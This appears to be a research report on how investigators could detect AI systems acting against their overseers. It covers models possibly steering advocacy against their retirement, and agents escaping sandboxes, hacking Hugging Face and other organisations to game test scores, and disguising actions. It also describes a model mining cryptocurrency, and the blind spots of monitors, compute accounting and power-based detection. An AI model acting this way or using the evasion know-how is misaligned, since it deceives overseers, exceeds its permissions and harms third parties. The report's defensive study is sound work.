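Some demands would weaken human control whatever the motive behind them. If OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights, it could never withdraw the model. That may not matter for a model from 2024, but it would for a far more capable one. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which would make attachment a safety problem in itself. Even if nobody plans it, when companies keep the models that people protest for and retire the others, the remaining models will tend to be ones that inspire protest. Lopez adds that future models will learn from their training data that the tactic has worked.

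Another test is whether a campaign fades when people lose contact with the model. About half of the accounts that Lopez followed stopped posting about spirals after August 2025, which suggests that GPT-4o had been sustaining the activity. The evidence is ambiguous, because the model returned within days and users may have lost interest. #keep4o has outlasted the model's retirement from ChatGPT, but supporters could still reach it through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models. That access ends on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). If the campaign then continued for months among people who had not talked to GPT-4o since, daily encouragement from the model could not explain its persistence.

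### When an agent recruits people

An AI that needs something done in the physical world could also ask individuals, and agents have begun to do so openly. In June 2025, Anthropic described an experiment in which a Claude model ran a small office shop and could ask staff at Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, to restock the shelves. That same month, agents in a public experiment called AI Village organised a gathering in a San Francisco park to celebrate a story they had written. A volunteer hosted it, and about 20 people came. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents hire people for errands. A *Wired* reporter who offered his services there mainly encountered publicity for AI start-ups.

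None of these cases shows an AI pursuing a goal of its own. The shop and the gathering were experiments in which people set the task, and commercial interest is enough to explain the publicity jobs. The cases do show that recruiting people is no longer difficult for an agent. As agents take over more ordinary errands, hiring somebody will become weaker evidence of a takeover attempt.

An investigator would learn more from the details of the job. It would be suspicious if the worker didn't know that the employer was an AI, if no identifiable person had funded the account, or if several workers each did a harmless part of something that none of them would have agreed to do as a whole. Models are quite capable of hiding that they are AIs. In a 2023 test in which people carried out some of the steps for it, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep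 out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. Paid work at least leaves investigators a payment record, whereas a volunteer who believes they are helping a friend might leave only a chat history.

UFAIR is a borderline case. Samadi founded it after a chatbot persona, Maya, said it wanted such an organisation, by his account. If the transcripts showed that Maya had proposed the group unprompted, that would be an instance of a model recruiting an advocate, but they would be much weaker evidence of recruitment if Samadi was already interested in AI rights and had asked a sycophantic chatbot what it would like. He would be entitled to campaign in either case.

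### The case against watching advocates

The strongest practical objection to watching advocates is that almost all of them are sincere. Suppose an AI had steered 60 of the 6,270 accounts in Wu's data, and a test could identify 80% of those but also flagged 5% of the others. It would flag about 48 steered accounts and 310 sincere ones, so about six in seven of the people under suspicion would only have expressed an opinion. Both the 60 and the test are invented, and a real test would probably be less accurate.

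The advocates may also be right. *AI rights will divide us* argues that if AI systems can suffer and people deny them protection indefinitely, the suffering could exceed all that humans have caused in history, because there could be billions or trillions of such systems. If officials treated concern for AI as a symptom of manipulation, they could use that as an excuse to ignore good evidence that the concern is justified. A commenter on *The Stakes of AI Moral Status* worried that highly persuasive AIs would convince people that AIs matter morally whether or not it was true, but added that AIs under human control might convince people of the opposite. A company that profits from its models has a reason to prefer that they deny having interests, so anyone looking for manipulation should look for it on both sides of the debate.

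Suspicion can also silence people. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about American surveillance, although reading them was legal. #keep4o supporters already object to accusations that they are deluded or that their accounts are fake, and in 13% of the posts with demands in Wu's data, users tried to correct such descriptions. Hostility may also strengthen people's attachment to AI. One user quoted by CivAI said they now talked almost only to AI because they had been bullied on a ChatGPT forum.

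Lopez did more than anyone to draw attention to the persona communities. Lopez was more comfortable with their rights advocacy than with any of their other projects, because it was mostly honest and is the accepted way for an unhappy group to seek change.

### Checking the source instead of the opinion

The best reply to these objections is that investigators can check where a campaign came from without judging what it argues for. Political finance rules already do this by requiring donors to identify themselves whichever side they support. A platform can apply the same standard to campaigns for and against AI rights when it looks for accounts under common control. Under fair rules, QuitGPT and Leading the Future would face the same checks as #keep4o.

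Investigators can also examine the model rather than its users. A provider could count how often each version of a model brings up its own retirement, rights or need for help when the user has not. If an old version did so in 2 of every 100,000 conversations and a new one in 20, a random sample of a million conversations from each would contain about 20 cases for the old version and 200 for the new, a difference far too large to be chance. The provider could remove names before counting and would not need to know what any user went on to post. Testers could look for the same behaviour by telling a model in simulated conversations that its developer plans to replace it.

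Such a count would have been useful in April 2025, when Lopez's cases suddenly multiplied. It would not show whether the model had a goal, but a model whose outputs start to include appeals for strangers to save it needs attention either way. The count would miss hints that the counting software failed to recognise as appeals.

A good argument for AI welfare is still good if a chatbot made it first. People also get their opinions from books, friends and advertising.

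The remaining problem is that only the provider can check the conversations, and it is often the target of the protest. OpenAI would have found it convenient to conclude that GPT-4o had manipulated the people demanding its return, and it would have had to read its critics' private conversations to find out. An outside auditor could make the result more credible without identifying any users if it received only the totals and enough access to confirm how OpenAI had produced them.

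## What would an AI-led intrusion look like before serious damage was done?

An AI that broke into computer systems would probably look much like a human hacker to its victims. It would need to get in, gain more access and move data out, and each step can leave records. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The first signs appeared two months earlier, and OpenAI staff saw several of them without realising how serious they were.

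### What defenders see at each stage

Security teams usually describe an intrusion as a series of stages, although real intruders skip, repeat and combine them.

| Stage | What defenders may see | A common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | A login from a new place or device, or at an odd hour | An employee is travelling |
| Exploring | One machine contacting many others in quick succession | Software that takes stock of a company's equipment |
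| Gaining privileges | A new administrator account; an ordinary account changing security settings | A new job or an urgent repair |
| Spreading | Connections between machines that don't normally communicate | A newly installed program |
| Keeping control | Regular contact with an unfamiliar outside server | Automatic updates |
| Moving data out | A large transfer, or many small ones to a new destination | A backup |

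These signs are more informative in combination. Suppose a company has 2,000 accounts, and on a typical day 1 account in 100 has an odd login and 1 in 200 gains a new privilege. The security team would see 20 odd logins and 10 new privileges a day. If the two were unrelated, they would occur on the same account only about once every ten days, so the team could investigate every case. In practice they would coincide more often, because an employee who moves to another office may log in from an unfamiliar place and also need new privileges.

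Hugging Face discovered the break-in by correlating its security alerts, which a language model helped to sort, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Elastic, which sells detection software, argues that the attack followed a familiar path and that Elastic's existing rules are already designed to detect such behaviour. Elastic has an interest in that conclusion, but the stages of the attack do match the table.

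### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's first access and its discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days in the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Mandiant (2026) attributes the overall rise largely to intruders who hide in network equipment that lacks standard monitoring. One type of malware stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so a victim that discovers an intruder after that may never learn how it got in.

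Victims noticed the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. An outside party told them in 34% of cases, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the same data. The remaining 14% presumably heard from the attacker, for example in a ransom note. The median time to discovery was nine days when victims noticed the intrusion themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them, according to coverage reposted on longform.social. These figures leave out undiscovered intrusions, so the true median could be much longer.

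The dwell-time figures also describe mostly human attackers. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and there are too few AI-led intrusions to calculate a median for them. The Hugging Face case suggests that even a much shorter dwell time could be too long. OpenAI's agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Even if a company had noticed them after one day, compared with the median of 14, they would already have had that access.

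AI can also speed up defenders' work. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, some of them decoys, and finished in hours what would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. Hugging Face had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines.

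### From the first message to the attack

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to have no direct internet access, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents could fetch software packages from an internal store called Artifactory. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

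The timeline comes mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who saw it, and what they made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message in the store asking other agents for a missing file | Other agents find such notes the next day. The report mentions no staff who did |
| 26 May | Agents use the store to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team sees an agent using the notes as a message board, and some forbidden internet access. The report does not say what the team concluded or whom it told |
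| 26–27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator rights over the store and probe the network | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the probing. Responders trace it to the test and find the message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The store fails under heavy use by agents | A second alert leads responders to an unauthorised administrator account. They treat this as a security breach, take the store offline and repair it. Testing resumes on 7 July |
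| 8–10 July | Agents reach the internet again, build a new message board and share Hugging Face credentials they found online | The report mentions no staff who noticed |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detects an intrusion and concludes that an AI agent system is responsible, but not whose |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
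| 19–20 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, which at first sees no connection with Hugging Face. The next day, staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files |

Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach, and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

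The first message came 60 days before the attack on Hugging Face's production systems. The internal team made its observations about 46 days before the attack, and alerts followed in June, 14 days before, and in July, six days before. OpenAI recognised its own part nine days after the attack began.

In May the agents were trying to get files that their training tasks required but that they could not reach. They did not find the credentials that led into Hugging Face until July, so they had not spent those 60 days preparing for one attack. Nobody could have predicted the target from the first message, but the message showed that supposedly isolated agents could communicate. Two weeks later they had reached the internet. OpenAI had good reason to stop both the communication and the internet access, whatever the agents were trying to do.

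### What 1,200 agents were doing

OpenAI invited researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the new message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing soon took part.

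Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed the scoring software would check how they got the answers, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

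So the agents were cheating on a test, not trying to take over. But an AI seeking power would need much the same things: contact with other agents, internet access, other people's credentials and control of machines.

### Which monitors were off, and which alerts people misread

The safeguards OpenAI uses in its products were not running in these tests. Those safeguards include software that blocks dangerous hacking requests and a second AI model that reviews an agent's riskier actions. When OpenAI later gave the second model the records of some of the agents involved, the model flagged most of their dangerous actions.

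OpenAI also monitors its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, but it had concentrated on agents that write code for its staff. It has since extended the monitoring to training and testing. It estimates that the present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That seems plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made the estimate knowing what had happened, and it does not say how many false alarms the system raises. OpenAI has accepted a 20% increase in computing costs for the new monitoring, according to The Next Web.

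The same article argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have found escaped agents only through audits and outside researchers, never through automated detection. OpenAI's timeline contradicts this, because automated tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The tools worked the first two times, but people underestimated the findings.

In June, the responders traced the alert to ExploitGym, a hacking test in which agents are supposed to probe computers. This innocent explanation was largely true, but it was little evidence of whether the agents were still contained, because activity from agents that had left their sandboxes would also have been traced to the test. The message board was much better evidence that they had left, since agents working separately on the test didn't need one.

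In July, the responders recognised a serious breach and fixed the flaws they had found in the store, but they did not address the agents' behaviour. The leaders in charge of incident response did not realise that agents were working together. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The pattern would have been much harder to dismiss if somebody had combined the internal team's observations from May with the two alerts, as Grabo's chronology of odd events is meant to do.

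OpenAI was also slow to stop the agents once it wanted to. On 19 July, responders began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI is now building tools to halt all runs of a given test at once.

During those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A more deliberate intruder might have tried to use those credentials to stop the tool from detecting it. The agents had already shown some tendency to falsify records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained actions that agents had successfully disguised, always on a small scale and apparently to fool the scoring software rather than people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both claims could be true if the monitors use a separate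 record, but an investigator should not rely on a transcript that the agent under investigation could edit.

### How far to trust these accounts

OpenAI investigated itself, and its report is the only detailed source for what its staff saw and decided in May and June. It has not released the instructions it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A letter to OpenAI from US Rep. Casar's office mentions reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. According to the letter, no OpenAI document has confirmed or denied those reports.

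The outside investigation doesn't fill these gaps. OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to dates that excluded the events of May, and its handling of the incident was out of scope. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable, so their counts are approximate. They took no payment, but they admit that when wording and editing the report, they considered whether AI companies would stay willing to invite outsiders.

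Hugging Face's evidence is more independent but covers only its own side. Its technical timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, reconstructs the roughly 17,600 actions it could recover. When Hugging Face first announced the breach on 16 July, it was still working out whether the intruder had reached any customer data.

### Incidents that came to light months later

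After OpenAI's announcement, other developers checked their own tests. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations. The earliest was in April. Neither Anthropic nor the victims had known about the incidents, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). In one case, a model given a fictional target attacked a real company of the same name and took several hundred rows of data. Meta also found that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

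The UK's AI Security Institute was quicker to notice a similar problem in its own tests. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reported that the institute spotted unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. But the agents had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July, according to the institute's paper, quoted in Willison (2026). The institute found 19 such actions in 122 runs and believes none caused harm.

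The next cases involved agents whose tasks did not include hacking. In September 2026, The New York Times reported four further incidents from May and June in which OpenAI's agents tried to break into government and university websites, sometimes successfully. Transluce, a laboratory that studies AI oversight, had identified three of them, and OpenAI confirmed all four, according to Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026). The agents were collecting ordinary data and turned to hacking when they had trouble getting it. The three incidents Transluce identified involved an Australian government health website, the University of New Mexico's digital library and Data USA, a site for public statistics. In each of these, the agents made only a few attempts, and Transluce found no evidence that any had worked.

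Transluce did this without access to OpenAI's logs by searching the public records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses, which agents had apparently used to get around access restrictions. The earliest traces date from 6 March, two months before the first message on OpenAI's internal board, and the latest from 16 September. The method can't find agents that didn't use this service, and the records of their requests don't always show who ran the agents.

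Australian officials reported actual breaches. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicines got into a government portal, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as a Medicare data portal that held private information, though the agents did not reach individuals' medical records. OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August while reviewing its past tests, and told the agency on 10 September. The Australian government had apparently not noticed the breach in the 12 weeks before OpenAI reported it.

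In most of these cases, the AI's developer or an outside researcher found the intrusion, rather than the victim. This may be because the intrusions were small. An agent that tries a few times to break into a website and then leaves looks like the automated probing that every public website receives.

### Can a victim tell that the intruder is an AI?

Speed is the most obvious clue. On 11 July, the agents attacking Hugging Face took 7,677 of the actions the company later reconstructed, or about one every 11 seconds all day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents also made many attempts in parallel from a large number of short-lived sandboxes, and separate agents repeated the same break-in.

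Another clue is effort out of proportion to the goal. Hundreds of agents broke into a company over a test score and took, among other things, a private archive of test data. A human criminal with the same access would more likely have looked for something to sell. But the agents also copied private source code, which a human spy might have wanted, so a victim who saw only the thefts could easily have blamed a human.

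Ordinary AI agents can also behave in recognisable ways. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues found in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* that AI research agents visit 70 to 140 web domains for each request, with timing distinct from people's sporadic browsing. These agents were doing legitimate research, so an AI intruder might not show the same pattern.

AI agents can sometimes be identified by the words they use. Reuters reported in September 2026 that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used a public wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, then had an AI search the web for the odd names these agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports that a group he belongs to has traced likely agent activity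 to at least 14 websites. This method worked because the agents wrote their messages for other agents to find. An AI that was hiding could use plainer words, and people could imitate these habits now that they are public.

None of these traits shows whether a person is in charge. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. It estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, at times making several requests a second, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. The hackers chose the targets, approved the main steps, and got the model to cooperate by telling it that it was testing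 a client's defences.

The victims of this campaign would have seen the same fast, parallel attempts that an AI acting alone would make. Anthropic could tell that people were directing the AI because it had the hackers' instructions. It noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, then spent ten days investigating, banning accounts and warning targets. It could see only what the hackers did with Claude, and security researchers criticised it for publishing no technical details that other defenders could check or search for.

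The more human attackers use AI agents, the less an intrusion's speed helps a victim tell whether an AI is acting alone. Suppose that 95% of intrusions by an AI acting alone happen at machine speed, as do 95% of those by people using AI agents, but only 10% of those by people working by hand. If one human attacker in ten uses agents, machine speed is about five times as common when an AI is acting alone as when a person is in charge. If half of them do, it is only 1.8 times as common. If all of them do, it is equally common in both cases, so a victim can't use speed to tell them apart.

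A lack of human instructions would be better evidence, but usually only the AI's provider can check for it. In the espionage campaign, Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. An intruder that keeps trying invented passwords may therefore be an AI, though a person who trusted an AI's list of passwords would do the same.

Hugging Face correctly recognised its intruder as an AI agent system. It suggested that the underlying model might be either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely available one with no restrictions. The model was neither of these, both of which would normally mean a human attacker.

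## Can stolen or unexplained computing power be noticed?

An AI needs chips to run, so one acting without permission would have to use someone else's compute or pay for its own. Careless thefts are detected quickly, sometimes within seconds. A patient AI could probably manage with an amount too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in use. The most advanced detection methods are also designed to detect model training, which such an AI might never attempt.

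### Four ways to get chips

| Source of compute | What might give the AI away | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer's chips | Chip-hours that match no approved job | The developer's engineers |
| A stolen cloud account or API key | Unfamiliar use; a higher bill | The account's owner; the cloud company |
| A model that someone else runs | Requests the owner never sent; a slow machine | The machine's owner |
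| An account it pays for | A false identity or an odd source of money | The cloud company; the payment company |

How much computing power an AI needs depends on whether it runs its own copy of a model or uses someone else's. A copy of a leading model needs several powerful chips with enough memory to hold its weights. An agent that sends its requests to someone else's model needs only an account and, by Bollinger and colleagues' estimate, about $75 a day.

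An AI can also misuse compute it already has. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on machines assigned to their tests, so a count of chip-hours would presumably have shown nothing missing.

### Counting chip-hours

Compute accounting means matching the chip-hours available in a facility to known and authorised work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) introduced the term more narrowly, for estimating how much compute a cloud customer has used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies it to whole data centres, where the declared uses should add up to the expected total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors check it, for instance by rerunning some of the listed jobs.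 The data centre must then show that the chip-hours not covered by the register are too few for anyone to have broken the rules.

A cluster of 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. An invented day's register might look like this:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | 168,000 |
| Serving customers | 48,000 |
| Idle chips and repairs | 21,600 |
| Unexplained | 2,400 |

The unexplained 1% equals 100 chips running all day. If one copy of a model fits on eight chips, those 100 chips could run 12 copies, each of which could work on many tasks at once.

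If an AI occupies 100 whole chips, the software that assigns jobs will list them as idle while they draw a lot of power, and an engineer who compares the job and power records will see the mismatch. Taking a little time on every chip is harder to notice, because the approved jobs run only about 1% slower and normal swings are at least that large. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites measurements in which temperature alone changed a cluster's output by 1% to 2% over a day. Overheating chips and congested network links cut output by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours.

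Engineers can detect smaller losses of computing power by averaging a cluster's output over many days. Suppose daily output varies at random with a standard deviation of 2%. A 1% loss would be too small to notice on any single day, but engineers who knew the normal level exactly would have an 80% chance of detecting it after (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² ÷ 1², or about 31 days. By then the AI would have used about 74,000 chip-hours. In practice, the normal level changes whenever engineers start a different job or update their software, and if the AI was taking chips from the first day of a job, they would mistake the loss for part of the normal level.

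Audits that rely on billing records are coarser still. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the usual formula:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. The proposal lets a cloud company assume a standard value when it can't measure utilisation. If the company assumes 40% and the actual figure is 44%, its total is about 9% too low, an error nine times as large as the diversion in the example.

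Baker and colleagues meant these proposals for a different problem, overseeing projects that use thousands of chips for months. A secret project of that size would leave many chips in the register unaccounted for. But they also assume that the data centre's owner may be hiding something. A developer whose own AI is taking chips is the victim, and can open every log and read every program. That should make the search much easier, as long as the AI can't edit the logs.

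### A model that mined cryptocurrency

Network traffic revealed the clearest published case of a model diverting computing power. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, a model for software work and other multi-step tasks. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to success.

One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. Something was probing the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptomining, which uses chips to earn cryptocurrency. The team first treated this as a conventional security incident, such as a badly configured network or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred at irregular times across several runs.

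The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The strange traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code, and the model's logs showed the agent starting the steps that caused it. In one instance, the agent had opened a reverse tunnel, a connection from inside that can let an outside machine past a firewall. It had also used chips meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the prompts or required for the tasks.

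Both the timestamps and the logs mattered, but the logs are better evidence of whether the agent was responsible. The timestamps alone would not have shown this, because malicious software that the agent had unknowingly downloaded could have produced the same timing.

The paper calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training. Earning money and opening outside connections fit the argument for instrumental convergence, but they are much weaker evidence that the agent had a plan. A model that learns by trying out commands might start a mining program without any use for the money, and the paper does not report that the agent tried to spend any. It also does not report how much compute was lost, so readers cannot tell whether compute accounting would have caught the mining.

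### An agent that people sent

In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an agent built to find other people's AI models and run on them. Symantec had set up a decoy posing as an unprotected AI service. The agent's operators sent the decoy their complete instructions, evidently believing it was a real model. Those instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*).

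People had ordered all of the crimes. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the operators instructed the model to scan for new targets, break into common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners. In a passage they called "Skynet", they told it to use its tools without asking and to keep scanning, infecting and mining on its own. They supplied about 74 tools and added text designed to stop the model from refusing. The hijacked model would have chosen the next step and the next victim, but people chose the aim and decided that it didn't need approval for each action. This is misuse, unlike the case of ROME, which no one had asked to mine anything.

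The decoy did not run the agent's tools, so Symantec captured an attack plan but did not see an attack succeed. How well the agent works is unknown.

The case suggests that defenders have an advantage when someone hijacks a model. The intruder has to send the model instructions, so an owner who records incoming requests can read what the intruder wants, while the victim of an ordinary intrusion has to guess it from the damage.

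Other decoys have caught similar activity. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes how three separate operators hijacked the lab's decoy model servers. Two of the operators used automated tools for breaking into systems. In November, The Hacker News' *Amazon Uncovers AI Agent Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify, and Other Apps* (2026) reported that attackers' agents had been stealing keys to AI services, and that the stolen keys were used to run the models that searched for more. An escaped AI could use the same method to keep itself running at other people's expense.

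### How common is ordinary theft?

Criminals attack AI systems so often that stolen compute, by itself, is weak evidence that an AI was acting on its own. Decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them from people or programs looking for exposed models or trying stolen keys. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, Microsoft, 2026) examines real attacks in which intruders harvested credentials and mined cryptocurrency.

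These figures count attempts, mostly against decoys. They don't measure what share of real companies have an illicit miner on their machines, and no good estimate appears to exist, so an analyst has to assume a base rate. If criminals mine on 1 in 1,000 AI clusters in a given year, and a cluster's own agent does so on 1 in 100,000, a newly discovered miner has about a 1% chance of being the agent's work. If the second rate is off by up to a factor of ten in either direction, that chance could be anywhere from 0.1% to 9%.

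Comparing the timing of network traffic with the agent's activity, as the ROME team did, can greatly raise a low initial probability that the agent is causing the traffic. Suppose the agent runs code a fifth of the time. Each unrelated burst of traffic has a 1 in 5 chance of occurring while the agent is running code, but traffic the agent causes always occurs then. If three out of three bursts match, the probability that the agent is causing them rises from 1% to 56%. If five out of five match, it rises to 97%. This assumes that the bursts are independent and that nothing else, such as downloaded malware, runs only when the agent does.

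Theft can be easy to detect early. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, describes planting decoy Amazon cloud credentials that raise an alert when anyone uses them. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets, and within ten seconds someone tried them on Amazon's cheapest text-generating model. No employee has a reason to use a decoy credential, so false alarms should be very rare.

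Attackers can start trying to use stolen accounts within hours. In October 2026 an attacker slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, a tool that many AI developers use, and people downloaded that version about 49,000 times. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that about four and a half hours after uploading the code, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon accounts to see which AI models they could reach.

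Some victims first learn of the theft from their bill. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, charges can reach $100,000 within minutes. Criminals who resell access have a reason to use as much as they can before the owner notices. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would keep its use small. If it spent $75 a day on the account of a company that already spent $10,000 a day, the bill would rise by less than 1%.

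### Detecting training from its power use

Outsiders who can't see a data centre's logs may still be able to measure its electricity use. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate at once, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. The cycle repeats about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference (running a trained model) has no such rhythm in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, because users' requests start and finish at irregular times.

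The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency fails. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method used in sonar and gravitational-wave searches. Their software cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how much each frequency stands out in each piece. It then looks for a strong signal whose frequency changes only gradually from one piece to the next.

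In simulated data, this method found at least 96% of unconcealed training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. With moderate drift it found every run, while the better of two fixed-frequency tests found 23%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. An operator can lower the detection rate by trying to conceal a run, but concealment uses up compute, and the method still detected most concealed runs over a full day.

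A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent data centre, because a day contains 288 recordings. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the day's recordings into one decision, which produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days.

In April 2026, Ansari could find no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Kimpson and colleagues have since reported one for simulations, but there is still none for a real data centre. They had to design their own model of the power that inference uses, and have not checked it against measurements. Some legitimate work, such as processing large batches of requests, might also have a regular cycle and cause more false alarms than they found.

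*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026) used real hardware on a much smaller scale, with a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. A physical side channel is a trace that a computer gives off simply by working, such as the signal this probe picked up. The table compares the two studies.

| | Kimpson and colleagues | Gargiulo and Kulp |
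|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Simulated data centre | One real chip |
| Sensor | Meter on the facility's power supply | Probe on the chip's power cables |
| Readings per second | At least 2 | 10 million |
| Length of recording | 5 minutes | 5 seconds |
| What it tells apart | Training and inference | Training, inference and non-AI work |
| Result without concealment | At least 96% of training runs found, with 1% false alarms | 97% of recordings correctly classified |
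| Effect of concealment | Lower detection; more compute for the same result | Lower detection in some cases; training 28% to 69% slower |

One meter can cover a whole building but can't show which chips are responsible. Probes can identify the chips, but each chip needs its own. At 97% accuracy, probes on 10,000 chips would misclassify about 300 of them at any moment, three times the number diverted in the earlier example.

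Software inside the computers can't alter either sensor's readings. Chips also report their own power use, but Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could fake those reports or replay old ones. An AI that controlled the machines could presumably do the same.

### An AI that never trains anything

A misaligned AI might want to train, perhaps to improve itself or build a successor, but it could persuade people, break into computers or order laboratory supplies using inference alone. Kimpson and colleagues look for signs of training and treat inference as harmless, so their approach would not distinguish a data centre running unauthorised copies of an AI from one that was following the rules.

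Gargiulo and Kulp's probe identifies inference, which would be useful on chips that should not be doing any. There may be few such chips, because reinforcement learning also involves a great deal of inference, as the model has to attempt each task before it can learn from the result. On chips that are allowed to run inference, the probe would show that a model was running, but an investigator would also need to know which model, and for whom.

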